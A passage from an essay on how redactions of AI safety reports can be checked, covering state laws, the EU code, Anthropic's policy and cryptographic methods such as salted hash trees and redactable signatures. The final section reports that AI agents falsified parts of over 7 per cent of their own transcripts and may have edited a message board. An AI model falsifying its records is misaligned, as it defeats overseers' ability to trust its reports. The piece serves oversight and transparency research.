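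METR also set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Its restraint may have been necessary because no company had to take part, but it means that an unqualified statement isn't evidence that the companies removed little.

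### Who may see the original and who can object

California and New York have passed laws requiring some of these practices. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety documents. Developers may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

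New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rule. Late amendments brought the act closer to California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the rule also covers the transparency report a developer must publish with each new model. Developers must explain their redactions only "where possible", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. This exception is sensible because an explanation can reveal a secret, but the developer decides when to use it.

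Both laws also leave open the gap that METR encountered in May. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the RAISE Act requires large developers to publish *summaries* of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that leaves an awkward result out of a summary hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. If the summary were misleading, the developer might break the separate rules against false statements, but someone would first have to discover the omission.

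Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice submit unredacted safety reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. They also publish summaries where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require them to mark or explain each removal.

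Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its commitments on dangerous models. The version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 provides for outside experts to review the company's risk reports in certain circumstances. These reviewers are to see the reports with few or no redactions and publish their views.

| Rule | Who sees the original | What the public learns about removals | Who can challenge them |
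|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody outside the company as a matter of course | Their character and justification, where possible | State authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | Nothing specific | The AI Office |
| Anthropic's policy | Reviewers chosen by Anthropic, in certain circumstances | The reviewers' opinion | The reviewers, but only through criticism |

None of these rules gives an ordinary reader a way to appeal. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a person can sue an agency that withholds a record, and the judge may read the original in private before deciding. A similar procedure for safety reports would let someone who doesn't depend on the company's goodwill apply METR's four criteria. State authorities could come close to this by demanding the originals that companies must keep. But they would probably need a reason to suspect a particular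 redaction, and its label may be the only evidence they have.

### Proving that the remaining text is unchanged

METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the 2025 report, but readers had to trust METR on this. Cryptography can replace some of that trust with a calculation that any reader can repeat.

The calculation uses a *hash function*, such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called its *hash*. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash except by guessing. If Company A publishes the hash of a log, it has made a *commitment*, which means it can keep the log secret but can't later substitute another without someone noticing.

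A single hash of the whole log stops being useful once Company A redacts something, because a reader with only part of the log can't recompute it. Ralph Merkle, an American computer scientist, solved this problem in the late 1970s with a tree of hashes. Suppose a log has eight entries, E1 to E8. Company A builds the tree in four steps:

1. It hashes each entry to get H1 to H8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that H1 and H2 give H12. This leaves four hashes: H12, H34, H56 and H78.
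3. It does the same again to get H1234 and H5678.
4. It joins and hashes these two to get a single hash, called the *root*.

Company A sends the root to the reviewer on the day of the test. Months later, it decides that E8 is too dangerous to release and gives her E1 to E7 along with H8. She hashes the seven entries, combines H7 with H8 to get H78, and continues up the tree. If her result matches the original root, the seven entries are unchanged. If Company A had altered E3, H3, H34, H1234 and the root would all be different. She also knows that E8 is the only entry missing. If she later gets clearance to read E8, she can hash it and confirm that it is the entry Company A originally logged.

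The tree also suits tiered releases. To check E3 alone, a reader needs only three other hashes (H4, H12 and H5678), and in a log of a million entries she would need 20. Company A can therefore give each reader only the entries she may see, and all of them can check their copies against the same root. Two editors could still withhold different entries, but they couldn't give two readers different versions of the same entry.

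Company A has to decide how finely to divide the log before it builds the tree. If the whole transcript of question 17 is one entry, the company has to withhold all of it to withhold the organism's name. Making every word an entry lets the company withhold only the name and still prove that the words "opened the file" and "answers" are original. The finer tree takes more storage, and it shows readers how many words are missing.

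### How a hash can give away a secret

Suppose E8 reads "M opened the file 'Organism X, answers'", and a reader has worked out everything except the organism, which could be any of 64. She can write all 64 versions of the sentence, hash each one and compare the results with H8. An ordinary computer does this in a fraction of a second. One version will match, and she will know the organism. Although H8 looks like a random number, Company A would have leaked all six bits of the secret by publishing it.

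Company A can prevent this by adding a *salt*, a long random number, to each entry before hashing it. With a 128-bit salt, the reader would have to guess the organism and the salt together, from 2^134 combinations. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take far longer than the age of the universe. Company A releases the salts for E1 to E7 so the reviewer can recompute their hashes, and keeps the salt for E8 secret. Each entry needs its own salt, because if all eight shared one, releasing the salt for E1 would also reveal the salt for E8.

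A salt can't fully protect hashed benchmark answers. In 2023 Paul Bricman proposed publishing the questions of a dangerous-ability test with only the hashes of the answers, and called the result a hashmark. A developer could hash its model's answers and count the matches without receiving an answer key. But everyone who uses the test must know any salt, so they can also check guesses against the hashes. If a question had 50 plausible answers, a user could try them all.

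Designers can slow down this guessing by using a slow hash function and choosing answers that are hard to enumerate. If each guess took one second, trying 50 causes would take less than a minute. An answer with five parts and 50 options for each would have 312.5 million combinations, which one computer would need about ten years to try. A thousand computers could still finish in under four days, and an expert or a strong model could rule out most of the combinations first.

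Hashed answers also need exact wording, because "Cause Z" and "the cause was Z" have different hashes. They therefore suit short factual questions better than long procedures. A hash check shows only whether an answer matched, so M would still have received credit for an answer copied from the file.

### Signatures that survive redaction

A matching root shows that a text hasn't changed, but not who wrote it. A *digital signature* shows who wrote it, because the author creates it with a secret key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An ordinary signature becomes invalid if someone removes even one word. If an outside evaluator signs a report and Company A then covers three passages, readers can't check that the rest is the evaluator's own text unless the evaluator signs the redacted version.

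Cryptographers developed *redactable signatures* in the early 2000s to deal with this. In a simple version, the evaluator builds a salted hash tree from the report's passages and signs the root. Company A can then replace a passage with its hash, and the signature remains valid for the rest, but it can't add or change text without the evaluator's key.

Removing words can change the meaning, though. METR described the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". If each word were a separate passage, a company could cut the last three and leave a signed statement that the risk was very low. The author should treat such a phrase as one passage, or use a scheme that lets her forbid certain removals. She should also avoid schemes that hide removals, because a safety reviewer needs to see the gaps. Such schemes can be useful for medical records, where a visible gap might embarrass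 a patient.

### Records that were false from the start

A commitment shows only that a record hasn't changed since someone made the commitment. Company A could delete an entry before building the tree and still pass every later check. It could also run a test five times, commit to all five logs and mention only the best. An outside party can make this harder by having Company A register each run before it starts and submit a root as soon as the run ends. The outside party would then notice if a registered run had no log, but it still couldn't detect an unregistered run.

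The system under test may have falsified the record. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave the Hugging Face investigators were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. But they estimate that agents had falsified parts of over 7 per cent of the transcripts. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. If OpenAI had built a salted tree from these files as soon as it stored them, every falsified passage would have passed the check, because nobody changed it afterwards.

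To find false entries, a reviewer has to compare the log with a second record that the agent couldn't alter. Wijk and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they traced board messages back to transcripts, although they couldn't rule out that agents had edited the board as well. Allowing for the missing parts of transcripts, they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They saw no sign of falsification beyond small tests, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.
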